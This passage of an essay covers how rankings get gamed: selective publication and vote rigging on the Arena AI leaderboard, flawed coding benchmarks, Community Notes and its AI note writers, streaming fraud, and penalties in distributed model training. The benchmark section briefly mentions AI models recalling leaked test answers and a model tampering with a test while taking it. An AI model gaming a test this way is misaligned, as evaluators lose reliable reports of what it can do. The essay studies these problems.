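so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The best models are much closer than that. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which is a lead of about 56 points. Neighbours in the ranking were therefore about three points apart on average, and a small error could move a model several places.

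*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and eventually its revenue. Arena itself has become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of Arena's money comes from the companies it ranks, so they have to trust it, much as bidders in a second-price auction have to trust the seller. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, which lets outsiders check part of its work.

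### The best of several tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The researchers found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model anonymously and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 versions in private testing in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March, and no academic laboratory had any.

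A company can gain from publishing only its best score even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300. Each copy gets its own votes, so some score above 1,300 and some below. If the typical error, called the standard error, is 10 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The company can then expect to publish a score of about 1,315, while a rival that enters one equally good model can expect 1,300.

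| Equally good entries | Average excess of the best score | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around ±20 points or more, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is not unusual. But a company that can choose which score to publish will publish the higher one, even if the difference is due to chance.

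Some companies also got far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of match-ups, whereas no model from Reka, a small start-up, exceeded 3.3%. Companies can train their models on this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

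### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of the models, Maverick, quickly took second place on Arena, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. Meta advertised the score of 1417 in its launch post and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which differed from the version people could download. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article also warned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

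In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human preferences. Arena released more than 2,000 of the match-ups for people to inspect and promised to tighten its rules. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

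The ten identical copies can gain only from luck, which matters less as more votes come in. With Maverick, Meta had advertised the score of an experimental version that people could not download. More votes would not have solved that problem, because voters did prefer the experimental version.

### What Arena disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected several of the study's claims. The biggest dispute was over how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues had reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. LMArena replied that this figure depended on how much variation between versions Singh and colleagues had assumed. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

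Arena has the stronger argument. The study is inconsistent, since elsewhere it gives the gain from 20 versions as about 50 points. A rough calculation also comes close to Arena's figure of 11 points. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal entries would score about 14 points too high. But if neighbouring models are three points apart, even an 11-point gain would move a model up three or four places, and a company may care most about its rank in the first days after a launch, when few new votes have come in.

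They also disputed how much of the data went to open models. Arena gave a figure of 40.9% and accused the study of claiming 8.8%. But the study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena denied giving big laboratories special treatment. It said that any company could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say they only learned that other companies were testing several versions when they asked Arena about something else. The rule favours companies with many versions to test, even if every company knows about it.

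Finally, Arena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which has only 500 prompts and an AI judge. This is a fair criticism. Scores on the two rankings are closely correlated, but the same training might not raise a model's rating with human voters by as much.

### How many dishonest votes would it take?

A company could also use people or programs to cast dishonest votes for its model. One rater among the thousands whose choices train a chatbot gains little by exaggerating, but a company has much more to gain from a higher rank. Two studies in 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to raise a model's rank. They used simulations to avoid distorting the real ranking.

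*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the order of the leading models. Moving a model by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found a more efficient method that could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes. Arena had about 1.7 million votes at the time, but a model's rank depends mostly on its own votes and on how close its neighbours' scores are.

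The first study estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences. Arena already had some, including bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Limits and logins raise the cost because an attacker needs more accounts. The study also considered rejecting prompts that someone had used before, which would add about $2.20 to each action. An attack that needed 10,000 actions would then cost about $22,000 more, which is still not much for a large company. The researchers concluded that Arena could make cheating much more expensive but couldn't prevent it entirely. Arena told them it knew of no real attempts.

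Min and colleagues tested three defences, and each worked only partly. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same kind of vote removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack. Looking for users with unusual voting patterns caught only some attackers. The third defence discarded votes that contradicted past results, but even its strictest version let the best attacks gain six or seven places.

That last defence also produces many false positives. Suppose Arena discards any vote against a model that wins the match-up more than 70% of the time. If one model beats another 75% of the time, Arena would discard every honest vote for the weaker model, and those votes are the only evidence that it has improved.

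### The rules in 2026

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only models that are available to the public worldwide, whether as a download, through a paid API or in a service such as ChatGPT. A company can get a preliminary score by offering a model early on Arena if it publicly commits to a full release within two weeks. If the company misses the deadline, Arena removes the model from the ranking until Arena can evaluate it again. A company therefore gains nothing from entering a model it never means to release, except up to two weeks of publicity.

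The company must also confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it has evaluated the released version. Meta could not have kept its second place under this rule. But the policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a substitution. Outsiders can inspect a downloadable model, but they have a harder time telling whether a company has changed a model that runs on the company's own computers.

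The penalty is also weak. Suppose a high rank brings a company $10 million of business in the first week and $1 million in each later week. If Arena discovers a substitution after a week and removes the model, the company loses the later income but keeps the $10 million. Estornell and colleagues assumed that an audit would take away a liar's whole benefit, but Arena can't undo the publicity from a high rank, and the policy includes no fine.

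A released model must stay available for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it. This discourages companies from winning a place in the ranking by briefly offering a model that is too expensive to keep running, though they could still withdraw it on day 31.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score even if it is bad. Companies can still withdraw an unreleased model or test several versions before choosing one. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal.

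Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model tested before release but gives no number of votes. Hays and colleagues show that companies gain no advantage from lucky scores in private testing if the final ranking uses only new votes. Arena's policy doesn't mention dropping the old ones. If Arena keeps 3,000 old votes and adds 3,000 new ones, about half of the boost from luck remains.

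New votes also don't affect the data that companies collect during private tests. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

### Asking companies to rank their own models

New votes also don't stop a company from openly releasing near-identical models. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, Arena's ranking method rewards a company for entering another copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of winning a category the company cares about. In simulations based on Arena's January 2026 ratings, entering a single extra copy raised some models seven places or more.

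Their solution is to have each company rank its own models. If a model then scored higher than one the company had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. For example, Cohere's two identical copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. If Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, its best score would have been 1,069. If it had ranked the other first, both copies would have scored 1,052. Cohere can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average its best score would be no higher than if it had entered only one.

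A company may still have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its best model is closed and a slightly weaker one is open-weight. If it ranks them honestly and the closed model scores low by chance, the open one loses points too and may miss first place among open models. To avoid this, the company might rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each category, or ignoring a company's ranking once there are enough votes to tell its models apart.

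### An audit trail for coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks avoid dishonest voters by using automatic tests, but the tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from public software projects and runs tests on its solutions. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. AI companies used it to advertise their models until February 2026, when OpenAI recommended that they stop.

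OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). For example, some tests rejected working solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. These models may not have broken any rule, unlike a model that tampers with a test while taking it, but their scores still overstated their skill.

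OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then also audited that benchmark, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. On that estimate, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests were too lax or because it remembered the answers.

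Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that reports the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, and the checks for leaked answers. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra proposes a second score for that part. If a model solves 80% of all tasks but only 65% of the clean ones, a buyer who sees both scores has less reason to pay for the extra 15 points, so a company gains less from training on leaked answers.

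The proposal has no penalty for companies that publish no trail, so it depends on buyers distrusting those companies' scores. It is also hard to apply to the private benchmarks that companies increasingly advertise. Ganhotra wants the same standard for private benchmarks, but publishing their questions would let models learn the answers.

An audit trail would also help when the auditor is a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* says OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to discredit SWE-bench Verified, because leaked answers can make rival models look better. OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, which makes that possible motive less worrying. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so its rivals can't check which tasks it called broken.

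## What have online platforms tried: reputation, fines and deposits?

AI companies build models to suit a leaderboard's voters, and people who make videos, songs and posts similarly tailor their work to a platform's recommendations. They make more of whatever the ranking promotes, and the ranking then learns from an audience that has mostly seen what it promoted.

Creators can also leave a platform. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a hypothetical platform with eight users and two creators, each of whom leaves if fewer than four people see their work. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves, and three users are left with work they like less. The platform could instead show the second creator's work to one of the five users who only slightly prefers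 the first. Both creators would then have four users and stay.

To do this, the platform has to know how large an audience each creator needs, but creators have a reason to exaggerate when asked. If the first creator claims to need five users, the platform can't keep both creators. Boutilier and colleagues compare this to an auction in which winners pay their own bids, because a creator who exaggerates too much may end up with no audience.

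Rankings can also have lasting effects on the audience. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that randomly gave active users either the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the curated one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching people from the curated feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following conservative activists they had started to follow while using the curated feed. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised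 rankings that reward engagement divided audiences further and led people to more extreme content.

A platform can respond by changing what its ranking rewards. It can also give participants something to lose if they behave badly, such as their reputation or money.

### How X decides which notes to show

X's Community Notes programme, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, relies on reputation. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a simple majority decided which notes counted as helpful, so the side with more raters could win every time. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced this on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" rule, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

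The rule treats each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the average rating, and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The last term compares the rater's viewpoint, f_u, with the note's, f_n, on a scale that in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from how they have rated other notes. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness, and X generally shows notes for which it is at least 0.40.

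Suppose raters on the left are at −0.5 on this scale, raters on the right are at +0.5, and all of them give an average note 0.3. One note gets 90 "helpful" ratings from the left and 10 "not helpful" ratings from the right. The algorithm in effect draws a line between the two groups' averages, 1 and 0, and takes the midpoint, 0.5, as the rating someone exactly in the middle would give. Subtracting the usual 0.3 leaves a score of 0.2, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 80% of each side finds a second note helpful and the rest don't, that note scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

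The second note still needs more ratings, because the algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero until the note has enough of them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. The second note would therefore need 36 real ratings to reach 0.40.

### Earning and losing the right to write

In 2022, Twitter announced that new Community Notes contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could only rate notes until they reached five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status the algorithm eventually gives the note, and falls when it doesn't. Writers temporarily lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five were judged not helpful. Twitter soon extended the entry requirement to existing contributors, and in a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's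 Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, it said the rule had greatly improved average note quality.

According to the Community Notes documentation, a rating generally counts towards a rater's score only if she made it before the note had a verdict. This stops raters from building a reputation by waiting for the verdict and agreeing with it, but they can still try to guess the verdict and vote for that instead of what they believe.

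In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this after the scores were introduced. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 raters active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings was 7.5 percentage points lower than other raters' behaviour would have predicted (p = 0.028).

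Alimohammadi and colleagues think that minority raters were conforming to protect their scores. But the link between people's politics and their votes would also weaken if raters had become fairer. Other things changed at about the same time. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note. The retreat from controversial notes is harder to explain as fairness, and it is worrying because a second opinion matters most on those notes.

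One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose votes are predictable once the algorithm has allowed for their viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. In tests on past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. The change would also remove the direct reward for conforming. However, someone who always votes for her own side is also very predictable, so the method might give more influence to some of the most partisan raters.

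Nobody at X decides whether an individual note is helpful, so a writer who disputes a verdict can only wait for further ratings to change it before the algorithm locks it two weeks after the note's creation. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that in Meta's version of the system, the author of a post is notified when a note appears but can't remove it.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that people see seem to be accurate, at least on subjects with good sources. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X, but other researchers did both studies.

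Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that X had published only 8.3% of all notes submitted by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that a note attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

Some good notes stay hidden because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at nearly 530,000 notes that had passed every other test but scored below 0.40. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day, so waiting longer would not have helped.

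Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong on all eight measures as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published nearly 36,000 additional notes, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. However, it left out about a quarter of the notes that X had shown. The replay doesn't show how people would vote if they knew about the new rule.

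Writers also get discouraged. According to Truong and colleagues, the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that a minority of contributors write most of the notes. Some contributors have motives other than public service. Indicator found that the most active account was tied to Web3 Antivirus, a security start-up that used an automated process to post notes on cryptocurrency scams. Those notes may well protect people, but they can also advertise the company.

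### Admitting AI writers

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer. Its developers let anybody build one, but a new AI writer has to pass three checks on its 50 most recent test notes before contributors see its work:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- An automated classifier must clear at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings must predict that enough of them will do well. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes already rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

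After that, the writer's daily allowance depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its notes. X leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer with 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. If only 15 were helpful, its hit rate would be 10% and its allowance 50. Like a language model on a test that deducts points for wrong answers, the writer does better to submit nothing than to submit a note that will probably fail. This standard is high compared with how people perform. Miller and colleagues report that people's notes are rated helpful 10.4% of the time and not helpful 9.0% of the time, a hit rate of 1.4%.

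R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined the first seven months of AI-written notes on X. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. AI notes also took less of raters' time, with 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

These figures cover notes on different sets of posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes were usually written earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher average scores (0.21 compared with 0.18). Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language,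 but also marked more of them as unnecessary, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Indicator found that eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, one system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues built it, so the team that sets the rules also runs the largest competitor. They explain that it uses only the public interface, obeys the same quotas as other writers and has open-source code, and that human raters still judge its notes. Other participants have to trust the team not to favour its own system, just as Arena's participants have to trust it not to favour the companies that pay it. But X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so its participants can check much of this themselves.

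### Can an organised group control the verdict?

A group can't get a note shown just by adding votes from one side. But *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford and X, found that coordinated accounts could create a false appearance of agreement between opposing sides. In simulations, fewer than ten ratings were enough to move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for being shown. The study covered only the core formula, and X has other safeguards that make repeated attacks harder.

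In response, X began to calculate a second score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the main one, the note stays hidden. A group can choose which notes to rate but not whom X asks, so if X asked one contributor in a hundred about each note, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, because a rule that requires agreement from both sides gives each side something like a veto. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. The algorithm normally removes raters who repeatedly disagree with its results. When about 12% of raters were consistently dishonest, they shifted those results enough that the filter stopped catching them, and no helpful notes got through. Real saboteurs might be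 less consistent, and the simulation isn't evidence that any such campaign has taken place. But it does show that when reputation is based on agreement, a large enough group of dishonest raters can make honest ones look unreliable.

### Fines for fake streams

Music services can penalise cheats financially because they already pay for streams. They generally divide a pool of revenue according to how often people play each track, so fake streams take money from other musicians. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he once calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, that came to about $3,300 a day. Spreading the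 streams over so many songs kept any one song from looking suspiciously popular.

AI makes this kind of fraud easier because the cheat no longer needs songs made by people. Deezer, a French streaming service, estimated in June 2025 that up to 70% of its streams of fully AI-generated music were fraudulent. In January 2026 it raised that estimate to 85%, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how well it detects both AI music and bots.

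Spotify's policy is to pay no royalties on any artificial stream it detects (Spotify, 2025). Under this policy alone, a cheat who is caught loses only what he spent on bots, so in April 2024 Spotify began fining the labels and distributors that deliver artists' music to it. According to TuneCore, a distributor, the fine is €10 a month for each track with high levels of artificial streaming.

Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* describes the threshold for the charge only as "very high rates". Hypebot's *Spotify to charge $10 per song for fake streams* cites several sources who put it at 90% of a track's streams. A song with 100,000 real streams could then have 900,000 fake ones before its distributor had to pay, while a new song with 100 real streams would trigger the charge with just over 900. Critics complained that this tolerates fraud by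 established artists. The criticism is only partly fair, because Spotify still withholds royalties for the fake streams it detects below the threshold.

The flat fee also deters small frauds much more than large ones. At half a cent a stream, 1,000 fake streams a month earn a track $5, so a fee of about $11 makes them unprofitable if Spotify catches roughly a third of such tracks. With 100,000 fake streams, a track earns $500, and cheating is profitable on average unless Spotify catches about 98%. The fee therefore deters a fraudster who spreads bots thinly over many songs more than one who concentrates them on a few.

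Spotify's minimum-stream rule affects the same kind of fraud. Since 2024, a track has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. Someone who spreads 50 million fake streams over 100,000 songs, 500 to each, now earns no recording royalties from them. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023) quotes Spotify's figure that 99.5% of streams are of tracks above the minimum, but the rule also stops payments to honest musicians with small audiences, such as one whose track had 900 streams.

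A third rule dealt with recordings of rain and white noise. A play counts as a stream after 30 seconds, so producers could cut an hour of rain into 120 tracks and get 120 streams from one listener. Hits Daily Double's *SPOTIFY LOCKS IN NEW ROYALTY RULES* reports that such tracks must now last at least two minutes to earn royalties, so an hour can earn royalties on at most 30 streams. Spotify has to detect cheating to impose the fine, but not to apply this rule.

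The fine may not reach the person who paid for the bots. Spotify bills the distributor, TuneCore charges the account holder, and FUGA, another distributor, requires its clients to investigate. The Source acknowledges that a label is not always responsible for the fake streams on its tracks, for example when it paid for what it thought was ordinary promotion. An artist contesting the charge has to start with the distributor, which did not make the decision and may not have seen the evidence for it.

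There is no good public evidence that the fines have reduced fraud. Spotify forecast that its new rules together would move an extra $1 billion over five years to artists with more than 1,000 streams a song, but some of that money comes from unpopular songs and noise tracks. To measure deterrence, we would need to know how many tracks attracted fake streams before and after April 2024, including those Spotify missed. A fall in detected fraud could just mean cheats had learned to stay below the threshold.

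### Deposits from strangers who train a model

A streaming service can bill a distributor it has a contract with, but an open network may not know who its participants are. Some AI projects, for example, pay strangers to help train or run a model on their own computers. An organiser can hardly collect a fine from an anonymous account in another country, so it may ask for a deposit first.

Prime Intellect, a start-up, used such a network in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Strangers' machines generated answers to maths and programming problems, and machines the company trusted used those answers to update the model. A dishonest participant could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as INTELLECT-2's.

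To catch this, each machine has to send a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and checks that the fingerprints match, allowing for small differences between computers. This takes much less computing time than generating the answer again, because the validator can process the whole text at once instead of writing it one piece at a time. Other tests check for answers that end suspiciously early. A formula also assigns the problems, so participants can't choose the easy ones.

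When it launched the project, Prime Intellect described a system in which participants put down a deposit that they could lose for faking their hardware or their answers. The company also set a 24-hour period in which it could reject work and take back the payment. This limit protects honest participants from losing weeks of earnings over one disputed result, but a participant who cheats undetected for 29 days and fails a check on the 30th keeps most of the earnings. Prime Intellect ran the validators, so a participant who thought a check was wrong would have had to take it up with the company.

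The finished model was slightly better at maths and programming than the one it started from, so training with untrusted machines can work. This doesn't show that the deposits helped, because there was no comparable run without them. The payment system was also still on a test network, where participants had less to gain by cheating than if large sums were at stake.

Templar, a project on the Bittensor network, lets strangers train a shared language model. Bittensor pays them in its own cryptocurrency. "Miners" train copies of the model on different pieces of text and submit proposed changes, which "validators" score. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. A validator measures how well the model predicts some text, applies one miner's changes and measures again. The more the predictions improve, the more the miner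 earns.

A lazy miner could copy someone else's changes to the model, so validators test each miner's changes on both the text assigned to that miner and randomly chosen text. If the miner trained on the assigned text, the changes should improve the model more on that text than on the random text. Copied changes generally won't show this difference.

Miners pay a fee to register with Bittensor. Those who cheat lose future income rather than a deposit, and newcomers can replace the miners with the lowest scores. A miner who gets a bad score from one validator has to rely on the others to outvote that validator. Lidin and colleagues used the system to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which learned about as much per training step as a conventionally trained one. As with INTELLECT-2, this result shows that the whole arrangement can produce a useful model, but it doesn't measure how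 much cheating the penalties prevented.

The validators also found a way to cheat. Bittensor pays them more when their scores agree with those of other validators, weighted by how much cryptocurrency backs each one. Since the scores were public, a validator could copy them without testing the miners. Suppose testing costs $100 a day and brings in $150. A copier earns nearly $150 and spends almost nothing. Honest validators therefore have a strong incentive to copy too, and if they all did, nobody would be testing the miners.

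Bittensor responded by letting projects keep new scores encrypted for a set period. A copier then has to use old scores, which match the new ones less closely if the miners' performance has changed. Community Notes similarly counts a rating towards a reputation only if it comes before the verdict. Encryption works badly when the same miners do best day after day, because yesterday's scores are then almost as good as today's. Hiding the scores for longer makes copying riskier, but miners who improve then have to wait longer to be paid for it.

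## Who bears the cost when honest people are penalised?

When cheating is rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly honest people. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 users cheat, and its detector flags 90% of the cheats and 2% of the honest users. It flags 90 cheats and 198 honest users, so about 69% of those flagged are honest. If the penalties deter half of the cheats, the next round flags 45 cheats and 199 honest users, and the honest share rises to 82%. If the penalties deterred every cheat, everyone penalised would be honest.

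Honest people can also lose out without being accused of anything, because a designer who fears gaming may raise the standard for everyone.

### The price of looking qualified

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a rule's social burden as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it. In the school example, deserving families own at least 100 books and can buy more at $10 each. If families are spread evenly between 0 and 249 books, a stricter rule keeps out more of the wrong children but costs the right ones more:

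| Books required | Undeserving families admitted | Average cost to a deserving family |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 in 100 | $0 |
| 125 | 24 in 100 | $22 |
| 149 | None | $82 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general if looking more qualified always takes more effort or money. Compared with the rule a designer would use if nobody gamed the system, any rule that handles gaming better also puts a higher burden on qualified people. They argue that designers should often choose a rule between that one and the one that handles gaming best. For instance, a university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test improves its decisions only slightly.

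The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some families live far from a bookshop and pay $15 a book. Requiring 125 books costs deserving remote families about $11 more on average than other deserving families. If the school requires 149 books, the gap is $41. A deserving remote family with 110 books would then have to spend $585 on a place worth $500, so it gives up.

The school could admit every deserving remote family by lowering the requirement to 133 books, but then nearby families would get in with as few as 84. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove a general version of this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. If everyone faces the same published rule and one group can game it more easily, any rule worth using errs only by admitting unqualified members of that group and rejecting qualified members of the other.

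Milli and colleagues looked for similar effects in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cut-off means creditworthy Black applicants must raise their scores by more to qualify. The researchers assumed a cost for each extra point, so their calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

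### Help that makes things worse

Hu and colleagues show that trying to help the disadvantaged group by paying part of its costs can leave both groups worse off, because a designer who knows that people can afford to do more may require more of them.

In the paper's example, quality runs from 0 to 1, acceptance is worth 1, and members of the disadvantaged group are qualified if their quality is at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the designer sets the bar at 0.398 and judges everyone in this group correctly. With a subsidy, the designer pays 44% of the group's costs but raises the bar to 0.546. Qualified members with quality between 0.3 and 0.348 are now rejected. A member at 0.35 is still accepted, but her own spending rises from 0.47 to 0.99, almost the full value of acceptance. The advantaged group also faces the higher bar and gets no subsidy.

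The subsidy backfires only because the designer raises the standard, and Hu and colleagues note that a conscientious designer can avoid this by judging people as before. The effect also depends on what the subsidy pays for. In their model it pays for gaming, whereas *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that lower the cost of real improvement but not of gaming. These subsidies narrow the gap between groups once they are large enough.

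Designers can overlook unequal burdens if they measure only the cost to each rejected person. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 30% in another, and each of them can get the rejection reversed by spending $200. The cost per rejected person is $200 in both groups, but the average cost per creditworthy applicant is $20 in the first group and $60 in the second. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring burden the second way. It also reports a training method that doesn't require data on group membership and that, in the paper's tests, lowered this burden for every group without reducing overall accuracy.

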